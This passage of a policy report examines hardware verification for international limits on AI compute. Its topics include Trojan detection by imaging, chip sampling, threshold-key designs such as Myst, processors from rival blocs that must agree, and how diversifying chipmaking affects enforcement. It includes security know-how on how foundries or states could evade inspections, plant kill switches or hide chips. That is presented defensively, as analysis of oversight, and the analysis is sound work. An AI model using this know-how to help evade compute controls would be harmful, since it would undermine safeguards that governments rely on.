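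The team's remedy was to bar the nine cell types in the five pairs from the 28 nm design, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A standard for security chips could require designers to do the same. This would not protect against a foundry that changed the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing any cell, since detecting such changes requires more expensive imaging.

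These results may not carry over to accelerators. The smallest process in the data is 28 nm, several generations older than the 4 nm process used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look more alike as they shrink. Accelerators would also take longer to scan because they are larger. Al Hasan and colleagues aim to scan a 22 nm chip of 4 by 4 millimetres in less than a day. An H100 has about 51 times that area, so scanning it at the same speed would take around seven weeks, before allowing for its denser circuits.

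*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests ways to shorten the wait. Inspectors could scan all of a chip's layers at the same time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, which may take 100 copies. They could also scan only the security module. With either method, they would need to confirm separately that the approved design has no back door, because the scans only show whether the chip matches that design.

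### How many chips to open

Because imaging destroys chips, inspectors can examine only a few, so a foundry can try to avoid detection by altering only part of a batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a foundry that uses a separate mask for a few smart cards used in bank logins. Inspectors who opened two or three cards would probably find none of the altered ones, and even a few altered cards could be very profitable.

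Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors extensively test about one finished device in 1,000, chosen at random. If p is the share of devices tested and n is the number of altered ones, the chance of testing at least one altered device is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a batch contains n = 1,000 altered devices and each has a probability p = 0.001 of being tested, the chance that at least one is tested is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give this figure correctly, but their footnote describes the formula as the chance that no altered device is tested. That chance is (1 − p)^n, or 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the batch has to contain about 2,995 altered devices.

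The table compares these chances with what an attacker could do with the altered chips, assuming they are H100s running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes one | Time they need for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,200 years |
| 100 | 9.5% | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 years |
| 2,995 | 95% | 13 months |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 117 days |

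Inspecting a sample of chips works well against secret large-scale training but does little to protect a valuable model's weights, because a single altered chip could leak them.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip. If they recognise only half, as the 2023 team did with replaced cells at 28 nm, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 falls from 63 to 39 per cent. If the foundry swaps cells that look identical, imaging will not catch the batch however many chips the inspectors open, so a better imaging method can help more than a larger sample. Aarne and Petrie also allow inspectors to save money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If they imaged one in ten of these, they would examine one in 10,000 overall, and the chance of imaging a chip from the altered batch would fall to 9.5 per cent.

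### Watching the factory

Inspectors can also try to prevent sabotage while the factory is making the chips. Aarne and Petrie set out a detailed scheme, aimed mainly at guarantee processors:

- The machines that make the processors would accept only the approved design, and an international representative would have to authorise any other.
- Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would keep someone on site. Staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies.
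- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and a random draw would decide which laboratory received each one.
- Processors would travel between plants in tamper-evident packaging.
- Inspectors would tamper with some sampled devices on purpose, to check that they disabled themselves.
- Each customer would receive a random mixture of devices.

The random mixture makes sabotage less useful even if nobody detects it. If a saboteur got 1,000 altered processors into a production run of a million, a customer who bought 10,000 would receive about ten of them. The saboteur's own government could not arrange to buy the other altered ones.

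To succeed, a saboteur would have to alter the machines while the overseers watched, corrupt the random draw so that the altered chips went to a friendly laboratory, and then hope that the final sample missed them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version of the scheme would make sabotaging production harder than other attacks. That seems right for attacks on many chips, provided that the overseers are independent. Aarne and Petrie also propose publishing the whole procedure and rewarding teams, including intelligence agencies, for defeating it in authorised tests. Keeping it secret would help little, because the most likely attackers are member states that already know the procedure.

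A foundry might resist having foreign officials beside its most advanced machines. The plan would be easier to accept at a plant that made only small security chips on an older process, where there are fewer trade secrets to protect.

### Splitting a secret over many chips

Factory oversight and imaging are meant to keep bad chips out. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) instead accepts that some chips may be bad, and describes a way to arrange them so that a bad one cannot compromise the system alone. The prototype, Myst, has 120 commercial smart-card chips on one board. A separate controller passes messages among the chips, and the design allows for the controller being bad too. In tests of the full board, the chips worked in 40 groups of three. The operator is supposed to choose each group's members from different manufacturers.

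A group creates a signing key as follows:

1. Each chip picks a random number, its share of the private key, and calculates a matching public value.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its public value.
3. Once all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their public values and check them against the hashes.
4. They add up the public values to get the group's public key.

The private key is the sum of the shares, but no chip ever holds the whole key. To sign a message, each chip uses its own share to calculate part of the signature, and the parts combine into a single signature. The hashes in the second step stop a bad chip from waiting to see the others' public values and then choosing its own to cancel them out.

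Splitting the key among several chips added little time. A decryption took about 119 milliseconds, and a group took less than 1 per cent longer than a single chip because its members worked at the same time. A signature took about 517 milliseconds for any size of group. Creating a key took about 300 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one, but keys are rarely created. The whole board could perform 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. The main drawback is that a group of three chips does only the work of one.

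Half a second is fast enough for signing a monthly report or a licence request. In a location check, the chips would have to sign after the timing ended, because a 517-millisecond delay would add 51,700 km to the maximum distance, more than the Earth's circumference.

If q is the chance that any one chip is bad, and the chances are independent, a group of k chips keeps its secret with this probability:

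chance that the group is secure = 1 − q^k

If each of three independently made chips (k = 3) has a 1% chance of being bad (q = 0.01), the chance that all three are bad is one in a million. As k increases, the cost rises in proportion, while the risk that every chip is bad falls exponentially.

If all the chips in a group must take part, any one of them can stop the group from working. An operator can instead require only k of the t chips. The secrets then stay safe with up to k − 1 bad chips, and the group keeps working if up to t − k chips don't take part. If three of five chips are required, the group can tolerate two bad chips, whether they leak secrets or stop working. Mavroudis and colleagues preferred to require every chip, because an operator can notice and replace a chip that stops but may never notice one that leaks.

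Myst protects keys, but it doesn't ensure that the signed information is true. If one chip counts an accelerator's operations and reports a false total, three uncompromised chips will sign that total. For the count to be reliable, each chip would have to count the operations itself. Mavroudis and colleagues also assume that whoever writes the software is trustworthy, and every chip runs the same software.

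### When the chips fail together

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the chips are bad for unrelated reasons. Suppose that each chip still has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, but a tenth of that risk comes from causes that affect all the chips at once. Reliability engineers calculate the joint risk like this:

joint risk = shared part + (unshared part)^k

= 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)^3

= 0.001 + 0.0000007

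The risk is now about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than before, and more chips barely reduce it.

| Chips in the group | All bad, no shared causes | All bad, one tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 1,000 |

To reduce the risk further, the parties have to reduce what the chips share. If they cut the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth, the risk for three chips falls to about one in 10,000. Chips from different foundries may still use the same source code, licensed blocks, firmware and testing laboratory. Three software companies make the tools used for most chip designs. Mavroudis and colleagues note that if a single company designs the chips, Myst protects only against attacks during manufacture.

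Software engineers have found independence hard to achieve. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes the majority answer. The method assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested that assumption by running 27 versions of a program, each written independently from the same specification, on a million test cases. As Ganssle recounts, many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected the assumption at the 99 per cent confidence level.

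Supporters of the method disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem their programmers solved. Three imperfectly independent programs can still be better than one, but multiplying their individual failure rates doesn't give their combined reliability.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently when failure rates must be extremely low. For example, a laboratory would need about 3 million runs without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that two versions fail together less than once in a million runs. Testing for the much lower rates that an aircraft needs would take too long to be practical.

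Sabotage is a harder case than honest mistakes. Programmers' errors coincide because everyone finds the same parts of a problem difficult, but a saboteur deliberately looks for a supplier that all the makers share. There is no frequency data for estimating q, and Mavroudis and colleagues concede that there is no commonly accepted way to estimate it. The formulas are therefore useful for comparing designs but not for certifying them.

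Independent versions of firmware are becoming cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that AI has revived interest in N-version programming, since cost was a major obstacle. But rival teams that use the same AI model might make the same mistakes. A standard that requires independent versions should therefore also require disclosure of the tools used to write and check them.

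### Two processors that must agree

Rival blocs are less likely than two ordinary companies to share staff, software or intentions. Aarne and Petrie suggest using the distrust between such blocs. Each bloc would design and make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and all of an accelerator's data would pass through both. If the two processors' outputs differed, the device would lock down.

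Suppose an American company owns the accelerator and the American processor contains a Trojan that halves the operation count it reports. The Chinese processor reports the full count, so the two outputs do not match and the false report never leaves the device. A Trojan in the Chinese processor would fail in the same way. Someone would need to compromise both processors to cheat. Countries outside the two blocs could also rely on the device, as long as they believed the blocs would not collude.

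Requiring the two blocs' processors to match prevents secret cheating, but it also gives each bloc a possible kill switch. A Trojan that made one bloc's processor give a single wrong answer on command would lock down the accelerator, and a bloc that had planted it in every device could shut down all the accelerators in the other's data centres.

Ordinary faults would also cause lockdowns. If each of a device's two processors had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, about 2 per cent of devices would lock down, or 1,990 in a fleet of 100,000. The specification would also have to settle every detail that could make two uncompromised processors produce different results, such as the time on their clocks or the random numbers they use. The device could repeat the calculation before locking down, which would prevent lockdowns caused by brief faults but not those caused by Trojans.

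How dangerous this is depends on what the device is for. If it only reports, a mismatch can alert an inspector while the accelerator keeps running, and neither bloc gains power over the other's computing. If it enforces a limit, a mismatch has no effect unless it stops the accelerator. Agreements that only require verification would therefore benefit most from paired processors.

Comparing the processors' outputs does not protect secrets. If both processors hold the key to a model's weights, a Trojan in either one could leak it through a radio signal or small changes in power use. Splitting the key, as Myst does, would fix this. Splitting the signing key between the two blocs' processors would also simplify the reports, because a valid signature would require both processors and no third component would have to compare the reports.

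Some component still has to compare the two processors before the accelerator obeys them. Aarne and Petrie point out that both blocs would have to trust the enclosure around that component, and suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to build them well. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

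In Petrie and Aarne's example, duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the accelerator's price. Their rough guide to what buyers would tolerate suggests that 10 per cent is more than ordinary regulation could support, so the scheme would need strong political backing.

### Majority voting

A device with three processors can follow whichever answer two of them give. Mavroudis and colleagues cite the main flight computer of the Boeing 777, which repeats calculations on three processors and takes a majority vote. An aircraft cannot lock down in flight when two processors disagree, so it needs a third.

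If processors from k of n makers must agree, any k makers working together can forge a result, and any n − k + 1 can halt the device. The same arithmetic applies to governments that sign firmware updates.

| Arrangement | Makers needed to forge a result | Makers needed to halt the device |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two, both must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three, all must agree | 3 | 1 |
| Three, any two agree | 2 | 2 |
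| Five, any three agree | 3 | 3 |

If each maker independently had a 1 per cent chance of supplying a bad processor, a matched pair would have a 0.01 per cent chance of a forged result and a 2 per cent chance of a halt. With a vote among three, each chance would be about 0.03 per cent. The vote is therefore slightly more vulnerable to forgery than the pair, but much less vulnerable to sabotage that stops the machine. If a tenth of the risk came from shared causes, the chance of a forged result would rise to about 0.11 per cent for the pair and 0.12 per cent for the vote. The vote's chance of a halt would also rise to 0.12 per cent. The pair's chance of a halt would fall slightly, to 1.9 per cent, because one bad processor is enough to halt it and bad processors would more often occur together.

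Two hostile blocs would struggle to agree on a third maker. If the United States and China each made one processor, the maker of the third would decide every dispute. China would object to a Japanese company and the United States to a Russian one, because either company could join its ally to outvote the other side. Five makers would leave the same problem, because the fifth would have the deciding vote if each bloc supplied two. A majority vote suits countries without fixed alliances, or a single company that fears a dishonest supplier. Two blocs that trust nobody else would have to accept the matched pair and its risk of lockdowns.

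Inspectors can compare different makers' devices more easily when they own the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers, which would expose a back door unless the suppliers had coordinated. If one device gives a different answer, the inspectors can set it aside and repeat the calculation on another without stopping anyone's data centre.

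### Why only the security chip may need several makers

Making a whole accelerator in several independent foundries would be extremely expensive, because each port takes about two years and only three companies make leading-edge chips. But Petrie and Aarne's interlock does not depend on trusting the accelerator, so a single foundry could make it. A Trojan in the accelerator could still damage the chip or corrupt its owner's results, but it could not sign a false report without the keys.

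The security chip is much better suited to being made by several companies. It is small and doesn't need the newest process, so far more companies could make it. Mavroudis and colleagues list NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung and Infineon among the smart-card manufacturers with their own factories. In the Bochum experiment, the imaging team found every change on the 40, 65 and 90 nm chips. A chip of a few square millimetres would also take far less time to scan than an accelerator.

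Chips made with older processes have circuits that are easier to read, which helps attackers as well as inspectors. But a modest chip can still be hard to break into. The smart cards in Myst had a level 4 rating for tamper resistance under an earlier version of the US standard.

Speed limits what an old chip can do. Baker and colleagues put the traffic between the accelerators in a server on the order of terabytes a second, and the traffic between servers around 100 gigabytes a second. A smart-card chip could not read traffic at either speed. One solution is to have a fast processor on a newer node handle the traffic, while several small chips from different makers hold the keys, keep the totals and decide whether to renew a licence. The small chips could check the fast processor by choosing random pieces of traffic without warning and examining them in detail.

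Inspectors would also have to check that the security chips control the accelerator. Baker and colleagues warn that an open-source root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to anything that matters. Even if several foundries made the security chip perfectly, the limit would fail if that chip did not control the accelerator. The connection between the two therefore needs the same detailed inspection as the security chip itself.

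### A slow chip that checks a fast one

A trusted chip made with an old process can also check the results of an untrusted chip made with a new one. Researchers call this approach verifiable ASICs (an ASIC is a chip designed for one purpose). The fast chip does the calculation and supplies evidence that the answer is right, and the slow chip checks that evidence, which takes far less work than the calculation.

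Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a simple check of this kind for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. Suppose a fast chip says that the product of two large matrices, A and B, is C. After the fast chip has committed itself to C, the slow chip picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and tests whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, each test detects the error at least half of the time. After 20 tests with fresh lists, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing all of them.

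If each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes 10^12 multiplications, while one test takes 3 × 10^8. Running 20 tests takes about 170 times fewer multiplications than the usual method. An inspector who repeats samples of an operator's work on trusted servers could use the test to check the largest calculations on much slower machines.

The test is exact only when the arithmetic is. AI accelerators round their results, so even an answer from an untampered chip fails by a small amount. If an inspector allows for rounding, a saboteur can hide small errors within that allowance. Other methods can check any kind of calculation, but Mavroudis and colleagues note that these add computing work and do not protect secrets.

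Correct answers are not enough to enforce limits on AI, because a chip can multiply every declared matrix correctly and use its spare time for a forbidden job. The slow chip would catch a Trojan that corrupted a rival's model, but it could not show that the fast chip had done nothing else. That still requires counting the fast chip's operations or comparing its declared work with its full capacity.

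### Old processors in warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors have tried to build a device that two rivals can both trust. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. The object's gamma rays would show this but would also reveal secrets of its design, so the device should show only "pass" or "fail". The owner has to be sure that it leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that the owner has not rigged the answer. As of 2019, after about thirty years of research, no system had satisfied both sides.

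*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1970s processor, inside an Apple IIe. The prototype records about 262,000 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups and compares the result with a stored measurement of a genuine item. In tests with radioactive sources, it detected subtle differences within two to three minutes.

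The 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, against 80 billion in an H100, and enthusiasts have mapped all its circuits from photographs. Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust it. First, it has so little computing power that adding a hidden function would be extremely difficult. Second, it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined. The second reason is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's ability to find a Trojan. Neither reason applies to the two new circuit cards in their prototype inspection device, although the designs of the cards are public.

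The 6502 runs at a million cycles a second, which is too slow to supervise an accelerator's traffic. It could perhaps compare the outputs of rival blocs' two guarantee processors, the one job that the blocs cannot leave to either side. If each output were a 32-byte hash, the comparison would take less than a thousandth of a second. A company still makes the 6502, but it might know what a new one was for, so inspectors would have to buy old ones at random from the second-hand market. That could equip a few inspection teams, but not hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

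For larger numbers, the parties to a standard could use a weaker version of the same idea. They could choose security chips that several companies had already sold for years to banks and phone networks, and buy them through ordinary distributors without saying what they were for. A saboteur would have had to alter the chips before knowing that they would matter to an agreement on AI. This protection would fade once the standard named the chips, so the parties would need to buy a large stock before publishing the standard.

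## Whether more manufacturers make limits harder to enforce

Separate manufacturers can expose one another's sabotage, but a limit on AI has to bind all of them. The case against diversification runs like this:

1. A limit works only if every maker of covered chips applies it.
2. Governments can achieve that today because so few companies make the chips.
3. Diversification adds makers, and governments with authority over them.
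4. Diversification therefore weakens the limit.

### How many uncontrolled chips a limit can tolerate

Whether every chipmaker must comply depends on the limit. An H100 running at full speed needs about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, so 3,200 of them need about one year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. If one in 7,000 of these lacked the mechanism that enforces the limit, someone who owned all the unrestricted chips could exceed a cap of 10^26 operations within a year.

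Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement need not be so complete. Better algorithms help large clusters as well as small ones, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use its models to defend against weaker ones. On this view, governing the most capable models as they advance is enough. That works for a rule such as compulsory safety testing but not for a pause. During a pause, the members' models would stop improving while an outsider's kept improving, so even an outsider with few chips would eventually overtake them.

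### What China already makes

The second step of the argument assumes a concentrated industry, but China has its own accelerator makers. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) reports figures from the research company IDC, which tracks 11 of them. Companies shipped about 2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, of which Nvidia supplied 34 per cent and Huawei 28 per cent. Alibaba's chip unit, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together supplied 19 per cent.

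Epoch AI's estimates for the whole of 2026 show how far Huawei trails in total computing power:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per accelerator | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates one version higher, between the H100 and its successor, the H200. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running finished models.

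The AI chip market is so large that even a small share of it is a lot of computing power. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. On paper they equal about 80,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in two weeks at full speed, or in six weeks at a third of that speed. A worldwide cap of 10^26 operations would need China to take part, even if few companies made chips elsewhere.

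Concentration among manufacturers did not keep Huawei out of the main supply chain either. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, that found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China.

Memory now limits Huawei's AI chip output more than logic does. An older forecast, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and estimated that Huawei could make millions of Ascend dies a month with at most 20,000 of those wafers. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own supply of usable memory would raise that to only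 about 11 per cent in 2028. Governments that wanted to slow a chipmaker outside an agreement would gain more by monitoring memory than logic.

### Which kinds of diversity weaken a limit

A TSMC plant in Arizona only adds a site to inspect. If Samsung makes a second version of a chip, the chip's vendor still designs the mechanism and signs the firmware. A new vendor adds another design to certify and another signing key to control. None of these changes weakens a limit much if the companies answer to governments that apply it. The risk comes from leading-edge foundries in countries outside the agreement, or in member countries that might leave.

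New foundries in allied countries would still buy their EUV machines from ASML. This shared dependence weakens resilience but helps enforcement, because the governments that control exports of the machines could cut off supplies to a foundry that dropped the mechanism. Allies could therefore rely less on TSMC without losing this control. If they also wanted a second maker of EUV machines, they would have to choose between resilience and enforcement.

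Strict controls can lead to new chipmakers. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very severe export controls speed up a rival's chip development, while very lenient ones let evasion continue. An enforcement mechanism that Beijing saw as a foreign off-switch could similarly push Chinese buyers towards Huawei.

### The closing window

Ansari argues that governments can require enforcement mechanisms in new chips only while a few companies in friendly countries make the chips, and that little time remains to develop the mechanisms. Ansari uses a schedule from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, which allows 18 months to four years for development and four more years for chips with the mechanisms to become widespread, or 5.5 to eight years in all. If development began in January 2027, these chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

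Ansari expects the opportunity to end in about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. Even the fast schedule would finish at about the pessimistic date, and the slow one about a year before the optimistic date. The schedule is based on a published estimate, but the closing dates are scenarios with no calculation behind them. Ansari says the opportunity is shrinking because developers are learning to train models over slow connections, better algorithms need less computing power, and chipmaking is spreading beyond a few allied democracies.

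Epoch AI's forecast suggests that 2032 is early for chipmaking to have spread. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then. The other two trends do not depend on who makes the chips, so they could end the opportunity even if TSMC kept its whole market. DeepSeek's planned data centre suggests that export leverage over China is already too weak for a fixed cap of 10^26 operations. Ansari's argument is a good reason to begin the engineering now, but it gives little reason to discourage Samsung, Intel or Rapidus, since their governments could require the mechanism as easily as Taiwan's could.

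### Conditions on sale, manufacture and hosting

A government can influence chipmakers it does not control by setting conditions on their customers, for instance by forbidding the sale of covered chips that lack a certificate of conformity to the standard. Nvidia would have to comply because it needs foreign buyers, but Huawei has less to lose. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the company has no plans for large-scale exports because demand at home exceeds supply. But Huawei has been looking at Malaysia and Egypt as markets, and a certificate rule would have more effect if buyers there adopted it before the exports began.

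Foundries can apply a condition too. The US rule of November 2026 that restricts remote access to chips also requires foundries and packaging companies worldwide to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). An agreement could instead require a certificate that a covered chip's design includes the mechanism before member foundries make it. Each new foundry in a member country would then apply the rule as well. Lists of accepted designers can also exclude those from friendly countries. Under the US rule, Israeli designers cannot count as "authorized", although Israel belongs to the American-led Pax Silica initiative.

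Conditions on hosting also apply to chips that have already left the factory. The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, the performance measure used in export controls, to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips among sites. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations.

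The American rule can also require new authorisation for chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts serving restricted customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Members of an agreement could similarly forbid data centres on their territory from renting out large amounts of computing power from uncertified chips. Enforcement would depend on honest records. The American rule applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use, and suppliers rely on the data centre's checks on its own customers.

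### What WTO rules allow

An international standard would make such conditions easier to defend at the World Trade Organization. Under its agreement on technical barriers to trade, a product rule that follows a relevant international standard and serves a legitimate aim, such as national security, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that complained would have to prove otherwise. A government that departs from a standard can lose a case, as the European Union did against Peru in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one species, although an international food standard let sellers use the name, with a qualifier, for others.

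Even with the presumption, an importing country has to treat foreign and domestic chips alike, so Washington would struggle to defend a rule that required the mechanism in Huawei's chips but exempted Nvidia's chips in American data centres. Government purchases fall under a separate agreement that China has not joined, so the agreement's members have more freedom to require certified chips from Chinese suppliers.

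These rules help willing governments adopt the same requirement, but they cannot make a government impose it on chips that its own companies make and use at home.

### Registers of factories, machines and chips

An agreement needs a way to detect uncertified chips. Aarne and Petrie propose registering five kinds of item and inspecting a random selection of each. The last column of the table adds the work that another manufacturer would create.

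| Registered item | What inspectors check | Extra work from another manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with the mechanism | The registered owner still has them, and nobody has tampered with them | Another certified design to recognise |
| Relevant chips without it | They are not part of a powerful unregistered cluster | Another company's sales records |
| Data centres | They contain no unregistered clusters | None |
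| Chip factories | They make no unregistered AI chips | Another plant to visit |
| Chipmaking machines | They are at the registered plant, on the registered production line | Few, if the same toolmakers supply everyone |

There are few enough factories for this to work. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen could make chips below 14 nm in 2023, and that governments can already use satellite images and electricity consumption to look for new factories or confirm that old ones have closed.

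The newest chipmaking machines are also easy to count, but a register of EUV machines alone would miss SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips on older equipment. The Match Act, which Eastland reports is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, is aimed partly at that equipment. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, it would press American allies to restrict both sales and maintenance of advanced chipmaking tools in China. Engineers who service a machine can confirm its location for a register, so inspectors would lose that information if toolmakers stopped servicing machines in China.

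Aarne and Petrie's list does not single out memory plants. A register should include these plants and the high-bandwidth memory they sell, given Huawei's shortage.

Trade statistics are less reliable than serial numbers for tracking AI chips. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sent them, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as coming from Taiwan in China's figures but as going to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Some of these servers contain no AI chips. Because estimates of China's computing power vary so widely, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for checks on cloud companies' customers. National registers may provide better figures. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI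 Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has promised to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use.

### One security chip for every vendor

The parties could have every vendor use the same security chip, which would avoid certifying a new mechanism for each one. Inspectors would already understand the part when a new vendor bought it, and every accelerator would count operations in the same way. Inspectors could also compare each vendor's purchases of the security chip with its sales of accelerators.

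Ansari warns that concentrating enforcement in one enclosed processor creates a single point of failure. If every vendor used that processor, one flaw would affect the whole industry. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If all vendors share one design, that is also the chance that every accelerator is vulnerable. With ten independent designs of equal market share, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6 per cent, but each flaw affects only a tenth of the accelerators.

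Having ten chip designs instead of one protects against accidents, because no single fault can stop all the world's accelerators, but it makes evasion easier. A violator needs only a few thousand chips and would choose the weakest design, so vulnerable chips from one vendor could be enough to break a cap. The parties would do best with very few designs, each made by several factories and tested far more thoroughly than a vendor could afford alone.

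Vendors could survive a stoppage at the factories that make security chips more easily than one at TSMC, because they could stockpile a year's supply. At a hypothetical $20 per chip, that supply would cost about $118 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators.

### Three foundries in three blocs

Suppose blocs A, B and C have one leading foundry each, and all three have agreed to put the mechanism in every covered chip. A's foundry makes 10 million H100-equivalents a year, B's makes 5 million and C's makes 1 million. If C then decided to break a cap of 10^26 operations, the chips its foundry makes in one month could exceed the cap in two weeks at full speed.

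C could leave the agreement openly, or stay and secretly make some chips without the mechanism. The table shows what A and B would learn under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | C leaves openly | C cheats secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports from certified chips | C's known chips stop reporting, but its new chips are invisible | Nothing, as the certified chips keep reporting |
| Licences that A and B must help to renew | C's certified chips stop, but its new chips need no licence | Nothing |
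| A shared security chip made in A and B | C stops buying it, and A and B know how many it has | C buys fewer than its foundry's output would need |
| Registers and factory inspections | Inspectors lose access, but their last visit shows C's capacity | Materials and machine time do not match the registered chips |
| Conditions on sale and hosting | A and B can turn away C's chips, but learn nothing about those at home | A and B notice only if an uncertified chip reaches them |

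If C leaves openly, A and B need only estimate how many chips it can make. Secret cheating is harder to detect, and only the shared chip and the inspections give a direct sign of it. To reach the cap within a year, C would have to hide just 3,200 chips, a third of one per cent of its annual output and much less than the ordinary variation in a foundry's yield. C could report working chips as defective, so inspectors would have to watch the rejects being counted and destroyed.

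Inspectors who visited the foundry and the packaging plants every three months would have a good chance of being there while a hidden batch was in production, because about 16 weeks pass between making an accelerator's logic and shipping it. Aarne and Petrie also expect intelligence agencies to help, for example by studying satellite images for unexplained buildings and noticing when AI researchers suddenly change their habits. If C's hidden chips ever reached a data centre, the data centre's power use would be another clue.

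Suppose instead that A had the only foundry. If C left, it would have only the chips it already owned, most of which would contain the mechanism, so concentration would help. But if A broke the agreement, it could stop selling chips to B and C, which could not make replacements. Having three foundries makes C's departure more dangerous and A's less dangerous. B and C might also refuse to join an agreement that left A as the only supplier, and a limit that only A applied would be weaker than one with three members and three foundries.

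### Chips sold without the mechanism

Whenever a standard took effect, many older chips without the required mechanism would already be in use. If that happened in 2030, they would amount to tens of millions of H100-equivalents, since Nvidia alone is shipping 23 million this year. If inspectors failed to find 1 per cent of this year's Nvidia output, the missing chips could perform 10^26 operations in about five days.

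The laws under discussion mostly apply to future transactions. In the March 2026 text that Rehman quotes, the Chip Security Act covers only chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country once the requirement applies. Under that wording, a chip already in a Malaysian data centre would need no security mechanism as long as nobody moved or resold it.

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census based on chipmakers' records and government registers. They expect good coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres. They recommend a low threshold for registration, because registering a chip is cheap and lets inspectors extend oversight later if the chip proves more dangerous than expected. The census could not prove that a government had no secret data centre, and a government might make its companies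 falsify their records.

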